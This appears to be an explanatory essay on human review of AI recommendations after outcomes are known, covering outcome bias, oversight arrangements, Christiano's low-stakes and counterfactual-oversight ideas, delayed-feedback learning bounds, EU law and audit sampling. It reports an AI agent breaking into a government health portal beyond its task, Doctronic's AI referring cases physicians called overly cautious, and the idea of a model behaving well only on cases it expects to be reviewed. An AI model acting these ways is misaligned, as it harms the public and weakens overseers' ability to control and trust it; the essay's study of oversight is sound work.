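# Human review of AI recommendations after the outcome is known

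## What it means to judge an AI recommendation after the fact

In after-the-fact review of an AI recommendation, a person judges advice that an AI system gave and somebody acted on, usually once the outcome is known. Lenders, hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use software that advises their staff on whom to lend to, treat, release or investigate. Much of this advice rests on predictions that can only be checked later. "Recommendation" here means any AI output that advises a person or institution what to do, and "outcome" means whatever can be observed to happen after the decision.

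Judging an AI recommendation after the fact is a slightly unusual form of human oversight. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists three points at which people can get involved (design, operation, and the inspection of failures in hindsight) and adds that "oversight" normally refers to operation alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight more broadly, as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system by monitoring it and intervening where necessary. They count retraining or redesigning the system as an intervention. A reviewer who reads last year's cases therefore meets this definition, provided that somebody can act on the findings.

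### The sequence, and a lender to illustrate it

The process has five steps. An invented lender, which makes small loans repayable over a year, will serve as the example throughout.

1. Recommendation: the lender's AI reads an application and advises approving or refusing it.
2. Decision: a loan officer accepts or rejects the advice.
3. Outcome: the borrower repays or defaults, and the lender knows which after 12 months.
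4. Judgement: a reviewer looks back at the recommendation and rates it.
5. Correction: someone changes the model, the approval threshold or the instructions to officers.

The AI advises on 10,000 applications a month. By the time the lender has full results for the loans it made in January, the AI has advised on about 120,000 more applications without learning from those results. The delay that matters is the time between a recommendation and the point when a review can change the system. It can be measured in months or in decisions, and for a lender this busy the number of decisions is more alarming.

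Real lenders vary in how much they leave to the officer. In WTOP News' *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026), an article on mortgages, the consultant Noah Kenney says approval takes eight minutes at Rocket Mortgage and Better, while Brian Grzebin of Univest Bank and Trust says his bank uses AI to summarise complicated tax returns and leaves the decision to a person. The invented lender is closer to Univest, since a person decides every case, with the AI's recommendation already on the screen.

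Organisations can carry out the first four steps and neglect the last. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed the logs of an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before it affected students, so it went into the model only once. The tutors doubted that their work made any difference, even after the researchers improved the interface. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, and they judged conversations without a later outcome, such as an exam result, to check them against. Still, the researchers seem right that no screen design can give reviewers a sense of impact when their findings rarely reach the system.

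### Who takes part

The EU's AI Act calls the developer that builds the model the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, here the lender, the "deployer". Baum and Laux (2026) adopt both terms in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* and point out that the provider is responsible for the system's design and updates for as long as it operates, while the deployer's shorter cycle of setting up, using and inspecting it takes place within that period. This affects who can carry out step five. The lender can probably raise its approval threshold in an afternoon, but if the model itself is at fault, the lender may have to persuade an outside supplier to retrain it.

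The loan officer is the decision-maker. The reviewer might be a credit analyst in another department, or the same officer a year later. The applicant is the person affected. Applicants supply the data and live with the result, but in this set-up they have no say in how the lender judges it.

The law does not always separate recommending from deciding. Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit-scoring firm, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision. The law may therefore treat a company that believes it only advises as having made the decision.

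Letting the officer review her own loans costs little, and she knows the files, but she also has to say whether she was wrong. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to fill both roles, but they warn of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Their main remedy is an independent reviewer higher up who looks at patterns across many cases.

### Three questions about one bad loan

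"Was this a good recommendation?" can mean at least three different questions: whether the outcome was good, whether the prediction was accurate, or whether the recommendation was reasonable given what anyone could have known at the time.

Weather forecasters have faced a similar ambiguity. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated consistency (how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement), quality (how well forecasts match observations) and value (how much decision-makers benefit from using them). Quality corresponds to accuracy. Value is close to whether things turned out well, although Murphy counts benefits to the decision-maker, and a loan also affects the borrower. Consistency is a weaker test than reasonableness, since a forecaster can honestly report a foolish belief.

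Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant has a 4% risk of default and recommends a loan of $2,000. The lender will earn $240 in interest if the borrower repays and lose $1,500 if the borrower defaults. The loan officer agrees with the recommendation, and seven months later the borrower defaults. The outcome was clearly bad, but the answers to the other questions depend on what the reviewer finds next.

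| What the reviewer finds | Did it turn out well? | Was the prediction accurate? | Was the recommendation reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 1,000 loans rated at 4%, about 40 defaulted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Of 1,000 loans rated at 4%, 90 defaulted, after a large local employer closed without warning | No | No | Yes |
| About 40 in 1,000 defaulted, but this applicant's file held a redundancy notice that the AI ignored | No | Yes, across the group | No |

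The default on its own hardly bears on accuracy. A forecast of 4% allows for some defaults, and this may have been one of them. To test the forecast the reviewer has to collect the loans that received the same rating and count. With 1,000 of them one expects 40 defaults, and if the loans are independent, chance will typically move the total by about six in either direction. Ninety is far outside that range. (Loans made in the same year share an economy, so the true range is wider.)

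Whether a recommendation was reasonable depends on the stakes as well as the odds. At a 4% risk, the average loan of this kind earns 0.96 × $240 − 0.04 × $1,500, or about $170. At 9% it still earns about $83, and the lender loses money on average only above a risk of roughly 14%. So although the AI understated the risk by more than half in the second row, "approve" was still the right advice for a lender that cares about profit. If the AI had missed the closure because its data were three years old, the reviewer could fault the model's upkeep, but not the choice to lend.

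The same reasoning applies to loans that are repaid. An applicant with a redundancy notice in the file may find another job within a week and repay in full, but the advice to approve the loan was just as careless as if the applicant had defaulted.

Decision theorists have argued for decades that one cannot rate a decision by its outcome. Ron Howard, the Stanford professor who pioneered decision analysis, made this point to Stanford Engineering. Poker players disparagingly call judging decisions by their outcomes "resulting". The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the correct play in poker is the one most likely to win, even if the probability is only 51%, and that a good player expects to lose many hands played correctly.

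A reviewer can still use outcomes as evidence. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, sort information into what only the decision-maker had, what only the later judge has, and what both share. Only the judge knows the outcome, so it cannot make the earlier decision better or worse, but it can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. A reviewer who knows only that a loan defaulted can reasonably suspect a bad decision, but the default becomes weaker evidence as the reviewer learns what was in the file. Baron and Hershey also accept that people can learn the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, just as someone can learn about the colours in an unfamiliar deck of cards by drawing from it. In practice, reviewers give outcomes more weight than this, an error known as outcome bias.

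To judge whether a recommendation was reasonable, the lender must keep the application as the AI received it, the risk estimate, the model version and the officer's reasons. It must also record the recommendation separately from the decision. When an officer refuses a loan that the AI recommended approving, there is no repayment to observe, so nobody learns whether the advice was good.

### When the human acts

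A person can enter this process at different moments, and the choice determines what that person is able to change.

In the lender's case, the officer approves each loan beforehand, an arrangement commonly called human-in-the-loop. Baum and Laux compare such a person to a gate because the process can't produce a decision without her. The label describes only her position in the process, so an officer who clicks "approve" on every loan the AI favours is still a gate, though Baum and Laux would not call what she does oversight.

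Alternatively, loans could go out automatically while a supervisor watches and stops the doubtful ones. This is called human-on-the-loop, and the human acts as a switch instead of a gate. The two setups can look nearly identical on a screen, but if the human is away, all the loans go out with a switch and none go out with a gate.

After-the-fact review, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous, happens once the decision has taken effect. The reviewer can have the model adjusted or retrained, which influences later loans, but cannot undo this one. Review differs from watching in whether the decision can still be stopped, not in how much time has passed. If the lender held each day's approvals overnight and an analyst read them before any money moved, she could still stop a particular loan, so Baum and Laux would count her work as a slower form of watching.

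The last arrangement comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, whose essay appears as Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Each time the system needs guidance, it tosses a heavily biased coin. On heads it consults a human, who may take as long as necessary and even answer long after the decision. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if consulted. The consultations give the system real answers to learn from, and because they are rare, one careful person can cover many decisions. Christiano's illustrative probability is 0.001%, which for the invented lender would mean one consultation every ten months, so a lender would presumably choose a higher one.

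In Christiano's design, the reviewer's predicted opinion determines what happens to every loan, including those she never sees, whereas an auditor who spot-checks 1% of loans has no effect on the other 99%. The design's weakness is that a system that mispredicts what the reviewer would object to will act on its mistake, and she will be consulted about that case only if it is randomly selected.

An organization can combine these arrangements. The hypothetical lender has a gate at step two and a reviewer at step four, and it could add random consultation at either step.

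### What the judgement is for

An organisation may judge a recommendation after the fact to hold someone to account or to correct the system. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight along similar lines. Their compliance layer is for enforcing legal and contractual obligations, and their systemic layer is for recalibrating, redesigning or retraining the system. The layers overlap in one of their compliance examples, in which a hospital officer uses patient reports to order that a model be retrained.

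Accountability usually concerns a single case. Baron and Hershey mention malpractice suits, liability cases and regulatory decisions, all of which ought to be judged on whether the decision was reasonable. According to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), a bank's credit file has to explain the decision to whoever opens it after a default, and a fluent machine-written summary may fail to show that anyone exercised judgement. However, people who expect blame have a motive to misreport what they knew. Baron and Hershey regard this as one of the situations where outcomes deserve more weight, because the decision-maker's own account is less reliable.

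Correcting a model requires evidence from many cases. One default gives the lender almost no reason to change its model, but 90 defaults when it expected 40 are a strong reason, even if every loan officer acted properly. A review designed to assign blame tends to gather the wrong evidence for this, because it starts from the loans that defaulted and leaves out comparable loans that were repaid.

The best-known method for training a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use widely on chatbots. People compare two or more outputs for the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to score outputs so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score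 of B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means about 73%. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. The raters' standard therefore becomes the system's objective. Raters normally judge an output within minutes of reading it. For a loan recommendation, that would be a foresight judgement, based on how the rater expects the loan to go, about a year before the borrower has repaid or defaulted.

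## When it is safe to wait for the outcome

A lender that reviews loans only after they have ended must accept the AI's mistakes in the meantime. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one bad recommendation can do, whether the harm can be undone, and how many more recommendations the AI makes before a correction takes effect. For the hypothetical lender, that number is about 120,000, or one year of recommendations.

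### How much can go wrong in a year

The lender can afford to wait for the outcome because a plausible mistake would cost it far less than it earns. Suppose a factory closes in a town that sends in 200 applications a month, the risk of default there jumps from 4% to 20%, and the AI keeps recommending approval for a year. At 20% the average loan loses $108, so the town's 2,400 loans lose about $260,000. If the other loans earn about $170 each, the lender makes roughly $20 million over the same year. It would lose $180 million if all 120,000 recommendations sent $1,500 to people who then defaulted, but nobody expects that.

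The borrowers are worse off than the lender. About 480 of them default on loans that a better-informed lender would have refused, and they don't have $20 million of other business to offset their losses. Anyone who applies this test has to say whose harm they are counting.

The lender's losses are also easier to reverse than the applicant's. The lender can make up its loss from next year's interest. An applicant whom it wrongly refuses can apply again, but if she lost her job because she couldn't repair the car she drove to work, a later approval won't bring the job back. The EU's AI Act lists criteria for adding new uses to its "high-risk" category, and one of them, in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. Under the Act, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. A discriminatory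 refusal would therefore presumably not count as easily reversible, even if the lender apologised and paid out the loan the next day.

If an error in a recommendation could kill a patient or bankrupt the institution, someone has to check the recommendation before it takes effect, however good the system's average record is.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, who devised the random-consultation scheme described earlier, has put this test into mathematical form. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that all that matters is the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He wanted to separate two parts of AI alignment: finding a good training objective and preventing sudden catastrophes. In a low-stakes setting, only the objective should matter.

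The formal version goes as follows.

1. The AI receives a series of inputs x[1] to x[T] and produces outputs y[1] to y[T]. For the lender these are applications and recommendations, and T is the total number.
2. U[t](y) is the expected utility if the AI gives output y at step t and is aligned at every later step, meaning that it does what its overseers want.
3. ρ is the most that U[t] can differ between two possible outputs. Counting only the lender's money, ρ is about $1,500, the difference between refusing a certain defaulter and lending to him.
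4. k is the latency. The developer can train the AI on everything up to step t before it has to make decision t + k. For the lender k is about 120,000.
5. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an equally capable aligned model would achieve. The O means "up to a constant factor".

The goal is attractive because the total permitted shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, T. Four times as many decisions double the total, so the permitted shortfall per decision, ρk/√T, halves, and it approaches zero over a long enough run. But Christiano notes that the bound is only meaningful if ρk, roughly the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

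Training case by case should be enough to reach this goal because the total shortfall is exactly the sum of the losses from individual outputs. To show this, we can start from a run in which every output is the aligned one and swap in the AI's actual outputs one at a time, beginning with the earliest. Each swap lowers the value by U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), where y\*[t] is the aligned output. Since U assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, the value after one swap is the starting value for the next, so the intermediate terms cancel when the losses are added. A developer who could measure these losses could train the AI to reduce them without working out how one decision will affect the next thousand, because U already includes those effects.

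Learning theorists call a sum like this regret, meaning how much worse a learner does than some comparison model over a whole sequence. If the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the bottom) and the comparison model is fixed, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each case, keeps regret to the order of ρ√T when k is 1. Christiano works through only that case and says he thinks longer latencies are basically the same.

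This also explains how retraining deals with changing inputs. Normally a model that did well on last year's applicants may do badly on this year's, and the developer has to anticipate the difference. A regret bound of this kind holds for any sequence of cases, even if next year doesn't resemble last year. When the factory closes, the model does badly in that town until defaults come in and the developer retrains it on them. If individual decisions are low-stakes, the bad advice in the meantime does little harm.

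However, the guarantee holds only while retraining continues, so a lender that freezes its model after a good year loses it. The guarantee also concerns only the average, so it permits long runs of errors. When a critic pressed him on this, Christiano agreed that one could get a bad result 1,000 times in a row. If those recommendations all concern the same town, a good average does little to help its residents.

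### What a year's delay does to the bound

Mathematicians' standard result on late feedback is more favorable to the lender than Christiano's formula. Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) shows that for convex losses, if each result arrives τ rounds late, the best achievable regret grows as √(τT). In Christiano's notation that is ρ√(kT), with k under the square root.

A thought experiment shows where the √k comes from. Suppose the lender has 120,000 separate models that take turns, so that each handles one application a year. Each model then gets the outcome of its last loan before its next application, so it has no delay. It handles T/k applications and has regret of about ρ√(T/k). The total regret of the k models is about k × ρ√(T/k), or ρ√(kT). No lender would do this, because the models learn nothing from one another, but a single model can achieve the same rate. Orabona's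 proof treats the late feedback as a very poor hint about the feedback that is still missing, and so reduces the main term of the bound from growing with τ² to growing with τ. With τ², tuning the learning rate would give τ√T, which is how Christiano's formula grows. His k√T is therefore best read as a cautious target, since he was defining what would count as success and didn't need the tightest bound.

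The two bounds differ greatly for the lender. Each recommendation can add at most ρ to the shortfall, so the total can't exceed ρT even if the AI learns nothing. A bound is therefore informative only when it is below ρT. Ignoring constants, ρk√T falls below ρT once T exceeds k², which is 14.4 billion recommendations, or 120,000 years of lending. The standard bound falls below ρT once T exceeds k, which takes one year.

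| Time spent lending | Recommendations (T) | Shortfall per recommendation under ρk√T | Shortfall per recommendation under ρ√(kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 120,000 | 346ρ | ρ |
| 10 years | 1.2 million | 110ρ | 0.32ρ |
| 100 years | 12 million | 35ρ | 0.10ρ |
| 120,000 years | 14.4 billion | ρ | 0.003ρ |

Even the better bound isn't much use in practice. After a century it still allows an average shortfall of 0.10ρ, or $150, when the average loan earns about $170. Bounds like these have to hold for the worst possible sequence of applicants, and real applicants are not trying to defeat the model. The lender therefore has to justify waiting with estimates like the one for the factory town. The formulas do show how much latency matters. If a missed first payment were a good enough signal to train on after one month, k would fall to 10,000, and the two thresholds would fall to 833 years and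 one month, respectively.

Recent work has refined these rates, but the refinements change little for a business like this. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives the best known rate for convex losses as roughly √(T + total delay), where the total adds up the delays of all the individual results. If every result is k rounds late, the total is kT and the formula is almost the same as before, but a borrower who defaults in month three adds only three months to the total. For losses with definite curvature, such as squared error, the rate is σ log T, where σ is the largest number of results outstanding at once. The logarithm grows slowly, but σ is also about 120,000 here, so, ignoring constants again, this bound becomes lower than the standard one only after about 300 years. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with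 Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and Zhang, 2025) had already presented a method whose regret follows whichever of the two bounds is smaller.

All of this assumes that the learner eventually finds out enough to tell which way to adjust. In *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026), Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy also treat the harder case in which the learner sees only the loss from the action it took. They split regret into a learning term, which would exist without any delay, and a drift term, which the delay causes. The drift term is still about the square root of the total delay, but the learning term grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T. The lender's problem is harder still, because an applicant it refuses leaves no repayment record.

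### Where the low-stakes argument gives out

Christiano acknowledges that his argument requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people, since overseers who have lost control of training can't correct anything. A loan model is very unlikely to do either, but he had much more capable systems in mind.

He also thinks a world of low-stakes decisions could be very dangerous. He imagines one with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still make that world much worse if people couldn't understand what the pieces added up to. Something similar could happen with loans. If a model turns down slightly too many small shops in one district, no single refusal looks wrong, but five years later the district has fewer shops. A reviewer who checks files one by one would probably never notice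 the pattern.

The argument for training case by case also assumes that somebody can calculate U. Christiano says nobody can hope to, partly because the right decision may depend on facts that stay unknown for years. The invented lender has its answer in 12 months, but a mortgage lender might wait for decades. He responds by asking only that the system do as well as an aligned model in subjective expectation, whatever the eventual facts. That seems reasonable, but it loses much of the advantage of waiting, because the reviewer must again make foresight judgements if the standard is what someone expects to happen.

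The √T guarantee for gradient descent also requires a convex loss, so it doesn't carry over to neural networks. Christiano replies that where gradient descent fails to find the best model, it would hold back an aligned system as much as an unaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He presents this as a heuristic argument, says the experiments he knows of broadly fit it, and says he would change his mind if others did not. The lack of convexity matters less to a lender that still uses logistic regression, a common method for credit scoring, because the usual loss for that method is convex.

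### The Medicare breach

A data breach in Australia in 2026 was discovered late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

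OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

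The same calculation about whether to wait for the outcome applies here, even though the agent acted by itself, with no official to accept or reject its advice. Nearly all of those billions of runs were presumably harmless, but ρ depends on the worst thing an agent can do in a single run. This agent could break into a government server, so by that measure the setting was never low-stakes.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to write to Services Australia, and the email then went unread for a day and a half. Faster review would have shortened only the time it took to find the breach. For almost three months, the agency that could close the hole didn't know about it. Similarly, a lender's analyst might find a fault in January and get the supplier to fix it in April.

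### What the law requires before the outcome and after it

The EU's AI Act calls for both human control during use and later review, and it does not let a company substitute review for control. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. An analyst reviewing the case a year later can do hardly any of this. For remote biometric identification, the Act also forbids acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

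Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this will achieve much. They argue that a duty on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that awareness is hard to enforce. The lender's supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the lender decides how much time the officer has for each application.

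According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. A lender that made 12-month loans and kept logs for only six months would delete the record of January's recommendations before learning how the loans turned out. A suitable period for a one-year loan is arguably more than a year, but the lender would be wise to keep the logs that long even if the rule is open to interpretation. Banks and other institutions under EU financial services law follow the record-keeping rules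 of that law instead.

The Act's closest equivalent to after-the-fact review is post-market monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, and some of the data may come from deployers. One purpose is to allow corrective action "in a timely manner", according to the Commission's *Recital 155* page. Neither text gives a figure for "timely", so the Act requires providers to learn from experience but doesn't limit how many decisions a system may make before they do.

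Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the date for credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028. The postponement does not mention the chapter that contains Article 72, but that article requires providers to check their systems against the postponed requirements, so it probably will have little effect until those requirements apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

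Existing systems get a further exemption. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could give the lender a perverse incentive not to redesign its model. If its reviewers found in 2028 that the model needed a thorough redesign, carrying it out might bring the whole system under the Act.

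The GDPR's *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the exceptions: the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. If a company relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

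After the *SCHUFA* ruling, the invented lender can't be sure it falls outside Article 22 just because an officer decides every case, particularly if the officer nearly always follows the AI. The right to contest would also help reveal mistaken refusals that waiting would miss. An applicant who challenges a refusal does so within days or weeks, and her complaint may be the only reason anyone reopens the file.

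## Choosing which recommendations a person reviews

A lender that reopens files only when applicants complain leaves the choice of files to dissatisfied applicants. It could instead have someone review every file, the files the AI marked as uncertain, or a random sample. These methods find different mistakes, and only a full review or a random sample shows how common the mistakes are.

The lender's computers can count defaults for every loan, which is enough to show that loans rated at a 4% risk of default are defaulting at 9%. But a person has to read the file to discover that the AI ignored a redundancy notice. In this section, an "error" is a recommendation that a careful reviewer would call unreasonable given what was in the file.

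### Four ways to pick files

Reading all 10,000 recommendations a month would catch every kind of error that reviewers can recognise, including the rare ones. But it takes many hours of paid work, so organisations tend to start with full review and reduce it later. Utah took this approach in a pilot that began in January 2026, which let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, clinicians review renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the third, they review only a random sample.

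Reviewing only bad outcomes takes much less reading to find each error, but it misses errors that did no harm and can overstate the error rate. Suppose the lender approves all 10,000 applications and the AI overlooks a redundancy notice in 100 of them. If 20% of those 100 borrowers default, and 4% of the others do, the lender has 416 defaults, 20 of which involve an overlooked notice. A reviewer who reads only the defaults finds about one error per 21 files, while a colleague reading at random would need to read about 100 files to find one. But she misses the 80 overlooked notices in the files of borrowers who repaid, and she would put the error rate at about 5% when it is really 1%.

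Complaints are also unlikely to reveal mistaken approvals, since few people complain about being approved. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) requires Doctronic to report user complaints and any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient has a bad reaction and tells only her own doctor, Doctronic may not learn of it and so would not have to report it.

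If a person reviews only the recommendations an AI is least confident in, they will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. This method therefore depends on how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked language models to answer multiple-choice questions and state how likely each answer was to be correct. Answers given with higher confidence were generally right more often. But on questions that included images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by almost 60 percentage points.

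Doctronic's AI refers complex or conflicting cases to a physician. TechTarget reports that it referred 28% of cases in the first data Utah released. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 69% of these referrals and called the other 31% overly cautious. Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, said the company could tune the system to approve more. But reviewing referred cases can only show where the AI was too cautious. To learn how often it should have referred a patient and didn't, reviewers have to read the cases it approved, as physicians still do in the first phase.

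A random sample gives every recommendation the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone complained. For the lender, a 1% sample is 100 files a month. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random files contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. For 100 files, this falls to 5% when p is about 3%. A reviewer who finds no errors in 100 files can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%, which could still mean up to about 300 errors a month among the lender's 10,000 recommendations.

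Finding rare errors requires far larger samples. A reviewer has to read about 3,000 files to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that occurs once in 1,000 recommendations, since the chance of seeing none is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. At 100 files a month, that takes two and a half years. If the AI makes 10,000 recommendations a month, it makes the error about 300 times over that period.

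| Random files read | Highest error rate still plausible if all are clean (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing at least one 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

The second and third rows roughly match Utah's plan. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) reports that, under the contract, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then review 5–10% each month. But Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample. If that phase still covers 1,000 patients with one renewal each, physicians would read about 100 renewals, and finding no errors in them would be consistent with an error rate ten times as high as finding none in all 1,000.

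### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

A lender can read extra doubtful files and still estimate its overall error rate, as long as it knows each file's chance of selection. The lender then weights each file it reads by one divided by that chance, which is the number of files that file represents.

Suppose the AI marks 1,000 of a month's 10,000 recommendations as uncertain. The reviewer reads 100 random files from that group and finds 20 errors, then reads 100 random files from the other 9,000 and finds 2. The raw error rate is 22 in 200, or 11%. But each marked file the reviewer read represents 10 files, and each unmarked one represents 90, so the estimated total is 20 × 10 + 2 × 90 = 380 errors, a rate of 3.8%. Nearly half of those estimated errors are in unmarked files. The estimate is shaky, because finding one more error in the unmarked sample would raise it to 4.7%.

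Choi and colleagues use the same formula and point out that the confidence figures don't have to be accurate, because they are used only to sort cases into groups. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of 8,000 questions correctly. With 200 human labels divided equally among the confidence groups, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size reduced this error to 2.46 points. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so the equal split did worse than random sampling and the proportional split did only slightly better.

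Weighting cannot correct for files that had no chance of being selected. If the reviewer read only the 1,000 uncertain files and found 200 errors, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. A sensible compromise is for the lender to read every serious complaint, counting each one once, and draw a random sample from everything else.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used a similar mixture. Two AI judges marked 3,000 answers and disagreed about 252 of them. One of the researchers labelled all 252, plus 252 answers on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdict. Each agreed answer in the sample was weighted to represent about 11 agreed answers in the full set. With this weighting, the better judge matched the researcher 91.4% of the time. Without it, the figure would have been roughly 77%, because disputed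 answers made up half of the labelled sample but only 8% of the full set.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

The lender can also use a random sample to teach the AI what its reviewers would say. Paul Christiano's random-consultation scheme, called "the human in the counterfactual loop", does this.

1. The AI reads an application and predicts what the reviewer would say about each possible recommendation if she were to judge it.
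2. It makes the recommendation that it expects her to approve of.
3. A biased coin almost always comes up tails, and nobody reviews the file. On heads, the file goes to the reviewer.
4. She waits 12 months for the outcome if she needs to, then gives her verdict, and the developer uses it to improve the predictions.

Because nothing has to wait for the review, Christiano suggests that a group, or even a whole democracy, could replace the individual reviewer, though he admits this would raise "a few practical issues".

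In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, on Arbital, Christiano argues that the scheme is closer to ordinary machine learning than it looks. Developers usually collect and label examples, train a model on them and then deploy it. This can go wrong because the world changes, or because the examples contain patterns that don't hold elsewhere. If most of the lender's old files came from a town where people with landlines happened to repay reliably, the model might favour landlines everywhere. Developers can reduce both problems by continuing to collect data after launch and by making it resemble the cases the model faces. Christiano takes this to its limit by labelling a random subset of the live cases, chosen only after the system has acted, and continuing to train the model on them.

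He claims that if the system can't predict which cases will be reviewed, there can be no noticeable difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases, so a system that behaves well on the reviewed cases must also behave well on the rest. The coin flip doesn't depend on what is in the file, so applications with redundancy notices, or from people with landlines, are as likely to come up heads as any others. If the lender reviewed only loans above $5,000, the model could learn to be careful only with those loans. For the same reason, the lender has to keep complete records of every case, and the loan officer mustn't know which files will be picked.

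Random selection makes reviewed and unreviewed files alike only on average, so 100 reviewed files may by chance include no example of a mistake that occurs ten times elsewhere that month. Christiano thinks the full scheme is overkill in most cases, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed cryptographically secure random numbers to choose training examples. He is more interested in showing that there is a robust method for extreme cases that takes fairly few resources.

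### What the predictor must already know

At the 0.001% review rate that Christiano uses as an illustration, the lender would review only 12 loans in a decade and would need 2,500 years to collect 3,000 verdicts. If the reviewer approved of all 12 loans, the true error rate could still be as high as 22%.

Such a small number of reviews can be enough only if the predictor already has nearly complete information about what the reviewer cares about. That includes why a redundancy notice matters, which grounds for refusal are illegal, and how she weighs the lender's profit against the harm a bad loan does to the borrower. Christiano expects a sophisticated AI to infer most of this from other sources. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" will expect objections to a plan that involves dropping them, even without having seen any boxes dropped. A language model given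 the lender's manual and old correspondence might make similar inferences, but a logistic regression trained on repayments could not.

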